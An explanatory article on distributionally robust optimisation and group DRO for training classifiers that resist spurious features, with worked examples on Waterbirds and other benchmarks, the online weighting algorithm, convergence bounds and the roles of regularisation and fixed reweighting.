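# Distributionally robust optimisation against spurious features, and when it needs repeated observations of the same object

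## Spurious features and the difference between average and worst-case training

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a machine-learning model to minimise its expected loss under whichever distribution in a stated set makes that loss highest. The loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. The ordinary method, average-loss training, minimises the mean loss on the training data and is also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It works well as long as the data a model is used on resemble the training data. DRO is for cases where they may not, and one of its main applications is to models that rely on a misleading cue.

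The usual illustration of a spurious feature is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a model can score well by using the colour of the ground. It tends to label a cow on sand as a camel, as Bell and Wang recount in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (2024). Medical models have the same fault. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite a pneumonia detector that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays, which happened to correlate with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

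The colour of the ground is a spurious feature, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but need not do so when the model is used. The shape of the animal is a core feature because its relation to the label stays the same when conditions change. Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for any correlation without a causal link. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, but Bell and Wang point out that their relationship is stable enough to be useful for predicting tides. They found very few machine-learning papers that relied on a causal definition. Researchers more often called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise, was one a human would not use, or did social harm. Of these reasons, the failure to generalise is the one that matters for DRO.

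### Two rules for sorting birds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds in which they controlled the strength of the spurious correlation. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training data, about 95% of waterbirds appear on water and about 95% of landbirds on land.

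A group is the set of all examples with the same class label and the same value of a chosen attribute. Here the attribute is the background, so two kinds of bird on two kinds of background make four groups. The table shows the group sizes from *Mind the GAP* (2024) and the errors of two hypothetical classifiers. The background rule labels everything on water a waterbird and everything on land a landbird. The bird rule uses only the bird and misclassifies 10% of each group.

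| Group | Training images | Errors of the background rule | Errors of the bird rule (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0 | 350 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 184 | 18 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0 | 106 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 | 6 |
| All images | 4,795 | 240 (5%) | 480 (10%) |
| Error in the worst group | | 100% | 10% |

(Readers who check these counts elsewhere may find them attached to the wrong birds. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, and Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, both swap waterbirds and landbirds. The smallest group is waterbirds on land.)

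On average the background rule looks twice as good. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero, against 90% for the bird rule. Average-loss training has no reason to care, because it weights each group by its size. Writing $e_1$ to $e_4$ for the error rates in the four groups, in the order of the table,

$$\text{average error} = 0.730\,e_1 + 0.038\,e_2 + 0.220\,e_3 + 0.012\,e_4 .$$

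A model can misclassify every waterbird on land and lose 1.2 percentage points.

Delzer and Bender observe that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training set, so average accuracy stays high until deployment. For Waterbirds, however, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, so the background rule would fail on half of the test images. But they weight the groups back to their training proportions when they report average accuracy, so this average measures performance on data like the training data.

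### Why training settles on the background

The two rules are a simplification, since a real network can use both the bird and the background. A large network can also fit every training image, which removes the trade-off in the table. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on average loss until it classified all 4,795 training images correctly, including the 56 of waterbirds on land. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. Group size in the objective therefore cannot fully explain the low worst-group accuracy. Many models fit the training data, and something in the training process selects one that relies on the background.

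Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argue that one reason large models rely on spurious features is that they tend towards the solution that requires less memorisation. A network that classifies Waterbirds images by background has to memorise only the 240 training images whose background doesn't match the bird. If it classified them by the bird and that cue failed on 10% of images, it would have to memorise about 480. In the paper's simulations, making the model larger hurt performance on the worst group only when the majority groups were large enough and the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the core feature.

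A classifier's reliance on a spurious feature also depends on the feature's scale. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) studied linear classifiers fitted to a network's internal features. When the two classes are separable, lightly regularised training approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest squared weights that put every example on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. Suppose the core feature takes values near ±1 and the spurious feature takes values near ±5. Reaching the margin takes a weight of 1 (squared, 1) on the core feature but only 0.2 (squared, 0.04) on the spurious one. In general, the squared weight needed is inversely proportional to the variance of the data along the direction used, so a feature that varies a lot needs only a small weight, whether or not it will still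 predict the class later. Holstege and colleagues found that rescaling the features to equal variance and removing the correlations between them improved robustness.

The order in which a network learns features adds to the effect. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a small network trained by stochastic gradient descent. The label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither predicts it alone, while a third input agrees with the label in most examples. They proved that the network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. The majority examples are then far on the correct side of the boundary, where the loss is nearly flat, so they contribute little further learning. If the exceptions are rare enough, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and zero on the minority, even with enough data to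 learn the true rule had the third input been absent. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the spurious one.

That last picture fits what Kirichenko and colleagues saw in trained image networks. They made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of training images. Worst-group accuracy after average-loss training was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4% respectively. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same three models scored 94.7%, 93.7% and 94%. All three could therefore recognise the birds, but they differed in how heavily the final layer weighted the background. These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, which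 might have supplied the bird features. But networks trained from scratch on simpler composite images gave similar results, except where the spurious feature was both perfectly correlated with the label and far simpler than the core feature. So in many cases the model has learned the core feature, but the training objective does too little to make the model use it.

### The other standard datasets

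Three more datasets recur in this literature alongside Waterbirds.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to classify whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. In the training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. *SAGE* (2026) still uses CelebA, along with Waterbirds, as a standard benchmark.

In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". When the second sentence contains one of those words, 76% of pairs are contradictions, compared with 30% otherwise.

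In CivilComments the task is to detect toxic comments on online articles, and the spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that includes CivilComments, combines eight identities with the two labels to make 16 groups. These groups overlap, unlike those in the other datasets, because one comment can mention several identities. Some comments belong to no group. Idrissi and colleagues also use a coarser version with four groups, based on the label and whether the comment mentions any of the eight identities.

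The accuracies below are for models trained to minimise average loss. Sagawa and colleagues report them for CelebA and MultiNLI, and *WILDS* reports them for CivilComments. The CivilComments counts are for the coarse groups, but its worst-group accuracy is the lowest among the 16 finer groups.

| Dataset | Training examples in each group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
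| CelebA (162,770) | Blond: 22,880 women, 1,387 men. Not blond: 71,629 women, 66,874 men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI (206,175) | Without negation: 57,498 contradiction, 67,376 entailment, 66,630 neutral. With negation: 11,158, 1,521 and 1,992 | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| CivilComments (269,038) | Identity mentioned: 90,337 non-toxic, 17,784 toxic. Not mentioned: 148,186 non-toxic, 12,731 toxic | 92.2% | 56.0% |

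The size of these gaps depends a good deal on tuning. Idrissi and colleagues also used average-loss training, but they chose training settings and stopping points by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data, and got worst-group accuracies of 79.7% on CelebA and 85.5% on Waterbirds. A gap can also have causes other than a spurious feature. *WILDS* raises the possibility that some CivilComments groups are simply harder, for instance because human annotators disagree more often about comments that mention certain identities. The test on grey backgrounds largely rules out such causes for Waterbirds, but CivilComments has no equally clean test.

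### The worst case over a set of distributions

DRO changes what training minimises. In the notation of Sagawa and colleagues, with $\theta$ for the parameters of the model, $x$ for the input, $y$ for the label and $\ell$ for the loss, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

The inner part is a candidate model's highest expected loss under any distribution $Q$ in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ (strictly the supremum, the smallest value that the expected loss never exceeds). The outer part minimises this worst-case loss over the candidate models. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, the formula reduces to the objective of average-loss training, which is to minimise expected loss on that distribution.

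Which of the two bird rules DRO chooses depends on the distributions in the uncertainty set. Let $m$ be the share of images whose background does not match the bird. The background rule has error $m$, and the bird rule has error 10% whatever $m$ is. In the training data $m$ is 5%. If the uncertainty set lets $m$ rise only to 8%, the background rule still has the lower worst-case error, so DRO chooses the same rule as average-loss training. If the set allows $m$ above 10%, DRO chooses the bird rule. If the set allows every mixture of the four groups, the worst case for the background rule consists entirely of mismatched images, and its error is 100%, compared with 10% for the bird rule.

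Sagawa and colleagues use the set of mixtures of labelled groups. DRO over this set is called group DRO, and it amounts to minimising the highest group loss. They warn that wider sets, such as every distribution within some distance of the training data, can produce overly pessimistic models, which give up accuracy to guard against distributions that won't occur in practice. Group DRO protects only against shifts that the groups can express. If the groups record the background but not the sharpness of the photograph, the objective doesn't guard against a chance correlation between sharpness and the kind of bird.

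Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, also minimise the worst-case loss, but their uncertainty set contains the distributions that differ from the training distribution by a limited shift in style features. They separate core features from style features, whose distribution within a class can change between settings. Examples of style features are image quality, brightness, colour and posture. Whether a feature is core or style depends on the problem, and they ask, for example, whether grey skin is part of being an elephant. A style feature becomes spurious when it correlates with the label in training. In one demonstration, the training portraits of people with glasses were of lower quality than those of people without. A network trained to detect glasses had an error rate of 2% on similar images and 65% when the relation was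 reversed. The style features are not specified in advance, so the method has to infer them from the data.

### Attribute labels and identifiers

Both uncertainty sets therefore need information beyond the class label, but of different kinds. Group DRO needs attribute labels, which here record whether the background of each training image is land or water. The trained model does not need these labels to make predictions. Group DRO also does not need more than one image of the same bird.

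The approach of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen needs an identifier, a variable that records which examples show the same object, such as the identity of the person in a portrait. It also needs repeated observations, meaning that at least some objects appear in two or more training examples with the same class label but under different conditions. Their conditional variance penalty increases the training loss when predictions differ between such examples. Identifiers for a small fraction of the images can be enough, and no one has to label or even name the feature that changed.

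Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also use the word "grouped", but with a different meaning from "group" in group DRO. Their grouped observations are examples that share a class and an identifier, such as two pictures of one person. A group in group DRO consists of examples that share a class and an attribute, and it may include thousands of unrelated people. A dataset can have one kind of information without the other. A photo archive with several portraits of each named person has identifiers even if nobody recorded the lighting. A set of X-rays from patients scanned once each may have a hospital label for every image but no repeated observations.

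## The group DRO objective and its training algorithm

The uncertainty set of group DRO contains infinitely many mixtures of the labelled groups, but to find the worst one it is enough to look at each group on its own. Suppose there are $m$ groups, and write $L_g(\theta)$ for the expected loss on group $g$. A mixture consists of weights $q_1, \dots, q_m$ that are zero or more and add up to 1. The expected loss under it is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when that group has all the weight:

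$$\sup_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta) = \max_{g} L_g(\theta).$$

Sagawa and colleagues make the same argument in terms of linear programming. The possible weights form a simplex, which is a triangle for three groups and a tetrahedron for four. A linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner, and at each corner a single group has all the weight. If two groups tie for the highest loss, any mixture of the two gives the same maximum. Under the background rule, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land tie in this way.

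In training, group DRO estimates each group's expected loss as the average loss over that group's training examples. The objective therefore does not weight groups by size, so the group of 56 waterbirds on land counts as much as the group of 3,498 landbirds on land.

### From divergence balls to groups

Earlier work on DRO mostly used an uncertainty set without groups, containing every distribution within a fixed divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of the training distribution. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) showed that this does not work for classification. Every distribution in the set is a reweighting of the training distribution. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the worst reweighting shifts as much weight as the divergence limit allows onto the misclassified examples, so the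 worst-case error depends only on the original error rate. Classifiers therefore rank in the same order by worst-case error as by average error, apart from ties at 100%. On Waterbirds, the background rule, with 5% errors, would never have a higher worst-case error than the bird rule, with 10%.

Hu and colleagues proved related results for the smooth losses used in training. For binary classifiers, DRO over such a set has the same stationary points as average-loss training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss mainly makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

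Hu and colleagues' remedy was to give all examples in a group the same weight. The user sorts the training data into groups, for instance by class or by the time and place of collection, and only the proportions of the groups may change. They still limited the size of that change. When they measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst case multiplied each group's share by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss. The later algorithm for group DRO uses a similar exponential factor.

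Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, applied the idea to models that predict text. They trained on a mixture of news and restaurant reviews and tested on reviews alone. A clustering method sorted the sentences into ten topics, and the uncertainty set capped the growth of each topic. With the cap they used most, a topic's share could rise to at most five times its share in training. Compared with average-loss training, this lowered perplexity on the reviews by 5.5 points. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

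Their training algorithm ranked the topics by average past loss and gave the maximum weight to the worst ones until the total weight was used up, so each sentence had either a large weight or almost none. Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings. They changed the weights gradually instead, removed the cap on weights so that every mixture of groups was allowed, and formed the groups from the class label and a spurious attribute.

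### The online algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues treat the problem as a game with two players. One adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss, and the other adjusts the weights to raise it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta).$$

The algorithm alternates between the two. It has one step size for the weights, $\eta_q$, and another for the model, $\eta_\theta$. Starting from equal weights, each step goes as follows:

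1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each group, and draw a training example $(x, y)$ from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on the example and multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; (x,y)))$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step scaled by the new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; (x,y))$.

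Because step 2 is multiplicative, a group's weight is proportional to its starting value times the exponential of $\eta_q$ times the sum of all the losses drawn from it so far. If $\eta_q$ is small, one unusually easy or hard example makes little difference, but a group gains weight for as long as its loss stays above the others'. The weights can settle only when the groups that hold them have equal losses. Sagawa and colleagues found that the running time differed from that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent by less than 5%.

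Programs process examples in batches, and how they fill a batch matters when one group is tiny. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, describe a version that draws batches from the whole dataset and corrects for group size by multiplying each example's gradient by $q_g N / n_g$, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $N$ the size of the dataset. On Waterbirds with equal weights, this factor is 21.4 for a waterbird on land and 0.34 for a landbird on land. A batch of 128 images contains 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, so the size and direction of the step depend heavily on which ones it contains. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, whose main concern is protecting the privacy of the training data, reduce this variance by drawing from each group in proportion to its weight.

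### Two rounds by hand

The background rule has a loss of 0 on the two groups where bird and background match and 1 on the two where they don't. To keep the arithmetic short, we use a step size of 1 and update all four groups at once.

In the first round, the weight of each failing group grows from 0.25 to $0.25 \times e = 0.68$, and the other two stay at 0.25. The weights now sum to 1.86, and dividing by that sum gives 0.37 for each failing group and 0.13 for each of the others. The second round multiplies the failing groups' weights by $e$ again, and dividing by the new sum gives 0.44 for each of them.

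| | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Weighted loss, background rule | Weighted loss, bird rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| After round 1 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| After round 2 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

The background rule's weighted loss rises towards 1, which is its loss in the worst groups. The bird rule's loss is 0.10 in every group, so its weighted loss stays at 0.10 whatever the weights are.

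Equal weights already put the bird rule ahead in this example, and the updates only widened the gap. The updates matter more when some groups are harder to fit than others, because then nobody knows the right weights beforehand. The example also holds the rule fixed, whereas in real training the model changes at every step, so its loss on the mismatched groups would start to fall as their weight rose.

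### What the convergence bound covers

Sagawa and colleagues proved how close the algorithm comes to the best possible model when the loss is convex in the parameters. Take the average of the parameters over $T$ steps, and let $\varepsilon_T$ be the difference between the highest group loss of that averaged model and the lowest value that any model in the family could achieve. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \le \frac{m}{\sqrt{T}}\,\sqrt{40\,\big(B_\ell^2 \log m + (B_\nabla B_\Theta)^2\big)}.$$

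The constants are upper limits on the size of the parameters ($B_\Theta$), the size of the loss gradient ($B_\nabla$) and the loss ($B_\ell$). Halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

Increasing the number of groups loosens the bound more. Each step uses one example from one group, and the proof multiplies that example's loss by $m$ to get estimates for all $m$ groups that are right on average, which also magnifies the noise. If all three constants are 1, the bound guarantees an expected error of at most 0.1 after about 153,000 steps with 4 groups and about 3.9 million steps with 16.

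To reach an error of $\epsilon$, the bound requires a number of examples that grows as $m^2 \log m / \epsilon^2$, partly because of how the algorithm samples. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to $m \log m / \epsilon^2$, close to the $m/\epsilon^2$ that any method needs. One of its algorithms draws an example from every group at each step. Another draws a single example, but updates the weights with a method for bandit problems, in which a learner sees only the outcome of the option it tried.

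None of these guarantees carries over to neural networks. They rely on a convex loss, for which averaging two good sets of parameters gives another good set. Linear classifiers with the usual losses have this property, but the average of two good networks may be bad. Sagawa and colleagues report that the algorithm behaved well on the networks they trained, which is encouraging but not a guarantee. Even for convex models, if the algorithm keeps drawing from the same 4,795 images, the bound applies only to the loss on those images. A large network can fit all of them and still fail on new images of waterbirds on land, which is why regularisation matters so much for group DRO.

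Convexity also affects whether training with fixed data weights can give the group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses and under mild conditions, the group DRO solution minimises the loss under some fixed weighting of the data. Without convexity, there may be no such weighting. In their counterexample with two data points, the group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimising any fixed weighted average of the two losses gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. So training a new network in the ordinary way with the final data weights from a group DRO run may not give the group DRO solution.

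### Groups that are hard for other reasons

The algorithm gives more weight to groups with high loss, whatever the cause. A spurious feature can cause high loss, but so can wrong labels and inherently difficult examples, and extra weight does little about those two.

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, tested this with a linear classifier on three artificial groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples. The correct rule was the same in all three, but Piratla and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels in the first group. A linear classifier can't memorise flipped labels, so the loss on that group stayed above the others and group DRO trained on it alone. On test data, the worst-group loss was 0.35 with group DRO and 0.25 with their own method. In a similar set-up with handwritten digits, an image network had a worst-group accuracy of 85.9% with group DRO and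 88.8% with their method.

Wrong labels do even more damage when the label helps define the group, as it does in Waterbirds. If annotators had labelled 1% of the landbirds on land as waterbirds, those 35 images would join the 56 real waterbirds on land and make up more than a third of that group. The bird rule would then appear to fail on about 41% of the group.

Even with perfect labels, a hard group can make group DRO favour the spurious feature. Suppose the photographs of landbirds on land were blurred, so that the bird rule had an error of 26% there. Compare it with a mixed rule that uses both the bird and the background, with these invented error rates:

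| Group | Bird rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (blurred) | 26% | 15% |
| Landbirds on water | 10% | 22% |
| Waterbirds on water | 10% | 5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 10% | 22% |
| Highest group error | 26% | 22% |
| Mean of the two highest | 18% | 22% |

Under the bird rule, group DRO would put the weight on the blurred landbirds on land, where the background is a helpful cue. Group DRO selects the mixed rule because it performs better on its worst group. If the blur will also be present in use, this is the correct choice under the group DRO objective. But the mixed rule still uses the background, so it would not satisfy anyone who chose the groups to remove the background's influence.

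One response is to compare each group's loss with the lowest loss a model could achieve on that group, as Oren and colleagues did in 2019. News is harder to predict than restaurant reviews however good the model is, so they used a simple model of word pairs to estimate each topic's inherent difficulty and subtracted that estimate from the topic's loss. Without this correction, training concentrated almost entirely on the news and the model did worse on reviews.

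Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, turned the correction into a general alternative to DRO. They minimise the highest excess loss, or regret, which is a model's loss on a distribution minus the lowest loss that any available model has on it. Their example has two distributions. The first always produces 0.1, and the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model predicts either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting 0.3 gives an expected loss of 0.04 on the first distribution and 0.29 on the second, and predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. DRO chooses 0.6, which lowers the loss on the second distribution by 0.03 but raises it on the noiseless first one by 0.21. Minimising the highest excess loss gives 0.3.

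Agarwal and Zhang also show that the alternative, minimising the highest excess loss, can select a poor model. Suppose three models have losses of 0 and 1, 0.5 and 0.9, and 0.51 and 0.4 on two distributions. The alternative selects the second model, whose highest excess loss is 0.50, compared with 0.51 for the third. But the third model, which DRO selects, is almost as good as the second on the first distribution and far better on the other.

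Later experiments suggest that the correction helps mainly when noise differs between groups. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) reports that, on CelebA, a faster regret-based method did better than group DRO when some groups had more noise than others, but slightly worse without the added noise.

Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, studied medical data in which each group consists of patients who had the same set of tests. Some tests say more about the outcome than others, so the achievable loss differs between groups. Their algorithm changes the weight update to

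$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\big(\gamma\,(\bar{L}_g - \tilde{R}_g)\big),$$

followed by the usual division. Here $\gamma$ is the step size, $\bar{L}_g$ is a running average of the group's loss, and $\tilde{R}_g$ is an estimate of the achievable loss. To get the estimate, they usually train separate models on each group, measure their loss on held-out patients and subtract a margin for uncertainty.

In Konti and colleagues' ablation, switching from raw to excess loss with everything else unchanged lowered the worst-group excess loss from 0.275 to 0.264 on a US health survey and from 0.177 to 0.165 on mammograms, but raised it from 0.197 to 0.276 on heart-disease records from four hospitals. They report no significance test. They conclude that excess loss helps when achievable losses differ between groups and the estimates of those losses are reliable. Reliable estimates are hard to get for small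 groups. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, the margin alone reduced the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027.

Excess loss is the same as raw loss for groups like those in Waterbirds, where every image in a group has the same recorded label. A classifier that always gives that label makes no errors in the group, so the achievable loss is zero. The correction can only make a difference when groups contain more than one label, as hospitals do, or when the task is not classification.

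Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for an estimate by minimising the average of the $k$ highest group losses, so that a single outlying group can't dominate. With $k = 1$ this is group DRO, and with $k = m$ it is the plain average over groups. In the blurred example, setting $k = 2$ makes the method choose the bird rule again, at 18% against 22%. But the method reduces the worst group's influence whatever the reason for its high loss, even if that group is the only one that exposes the spurious feature.

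The method that Piratla and colleagues propose, Common Gradient Descent, doesn't rank groups by their own losses at all. It asks which group's gradient step would most reduce the average loss over all groups, and it raises that group's weight. With $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss on group $i$ and $\alpha_i$ for its weight, the basic update is

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i \exp\Big(\eta_\alpha\, g_i \cdot \sum_j g_j\Big),$$

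again followed by division so that the weights add up to 1. In the version they use in practice, the angle between the gradients and the size of the losses determine the update. A group with flipped labels gains less weight this way, because training on it does less for the others.

In a second artificial test, a spurious feature always agreed with the label in one group of 490 examples, always disagreed in a group of 20, and agreed 60% of the time in another group of 490. Group DRO divided its weight between the first two groups so that their opposite correlations cancelled out. That avoided the spurious feature, but half of the training depended on 20 examples. Common Gradient Descent mostly used the third group, where the correlation was weak, and had a worst-group test loss of 0.43, compared with 0.70 for group DRO.

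Waterbirds has no such group, since the background is constant within each one. Piratla and colleagues still measured a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% there for their method, compared with 85.0% for group DRO, although Sagawa and colleagues had reached 91.4% with group DRO under their own tuning. The theory behind the two methods also differs. Piratla and colleagues proved that their method converges even for non-convex losses, but to a stationary point of the average group loss, with no guarantee about the highest group loss.

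## How much regularisation and data balancing contribute

Group DRO lowers the highest group loss on the training data, but a network that fits every training example already has group losses close to zero. If it gives the correct label a probability of 99.9% on every training image, then cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is minus the natural logarithm of 0.999, or about 0.001, for each image. The average loss and the highest group loss are therefore both about 0.001, and no other model can improve on either by more than that. The group weights also barely change, because with the step size of 0.1 that Idrissi and colleagues use, a loss of 0.001 multiplies a group's weight by only 1.0001.

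Such a network can still do badly on new images. A group's expected loss is its training loss plus a generalisation gap, and group DRO acts only on the training loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with stronger regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. One form was a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters. They raised its coefficient from 0.0001, the usual value for ResNet-50, to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other was early stopping, with one pass through the data instead of 300 on Waterbirds, one instead of 50 on CelebA, and three instead of 20 on MultiNLI. The table gives their test accuracies in per cent.

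| Setting | Dataset | Average, average-loss training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, average-loss training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
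| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 16.9 points on Waterbirds but made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe these results as no improvement, which does not fit the Waterbirds gain, since the sampling error there is only about two points. They don't explain the exception. Perhaps the group weights shaped the network early in training, before the losses vanished, and later passes did not undo the effect.

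Regularisation without group DRO lowered accuracy in the worst group. Under the strong penalty, a network can no longer fit every image, and training on average loss fits the smallest group poorly because errors there raise the average least. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% even on the training images, while group DRO with the same penalty kept it at 97.5%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to the test images.

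Average accuracy usually fell, by one to three points with early stopping. Some loss is expected, because using a spurious feature can improve predictions while the correlation holds. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a regression model's reliance on a spurious feature and its test loss on data like the training data.

The right kind of regularisation also depended on the model. For BERT, the language model used on MultiNLI, none of the seven penalty strengths tried between 0.01 and 10 improved worst-group accuracy. Group DRO gained an advantage only with early stopping.

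### Allowing for small groups

Even with the strong penalty, the generalisation gap varied between groups. For group DRO on Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest. Equal training losses would therefore lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss:

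$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \Big\{ \hat L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}.$$

Here $\hat L_g$ is the average training loss of group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group, and $C$ is a tunable constant. With $C = 2$, the adjustment is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. If training equalises the two adjusted losses, the training loss will be 0.23 lower for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land. The adjustment would have no effect in average-loss training, because it would add the same constant to every model's loss.

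On Waterbirds the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA the changes were small, from 86.7% to 87.8% in the worst group and from 93.5% to 93.4% on average. CelebA's smallest group has 1,387 images, and the strong penalty had already made the gaps more even.

The square root comes from theoretical bounds on overfitting, which typically shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size. It is a rule of thumb, because two groups of equal size can overfit to different degrees. Sagawa and colleagues chose $C$ on validation data. At $C = 4$ the correction was too large, and the small groups did better while landbirds on land did worse.

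### Replacing group DRO with fixed weights

Group DRO trains on weighted data, so a simpler method might get the same result by fixing the weights in advance. This usually means weighting each example by the inverse of its group's size, so that all groups count equally. Sagawa and colleagues compared this method with group DRO. They tuned the penalty strength and stopping point for both methods, and the group adjustment for group DRO. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

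| Dataset | Average-loss training | Inverse-size weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Fixed weights account for most of the gain on the two image datasets but none of it on MultiNLI, where they seem to have overemphasised the rarest group to the detriment of the others.

The proof that suitable fixed weights exist for convex losses goes back to the game between the model and the weights. When the loss is convex and the sets of models and distributions are convex, closed and bounded, it makes no difference which player moves first:

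$$\min_\theta \max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; z)] = \max_Q \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; z)],$$

where $z$ is a data point. There is then a pair $(\theta^*, Q^*)$ from which neither player can gain by moving alone. Since $\theta^*$ is a best reply to $Q^*$, it minimises the ordinary expected loss on data distributed as $Q^*$. The catch is that finding $Q^*$ means solving the DRO problem first, and nothing guarantees that $Q^*$ gives every group the same weight.

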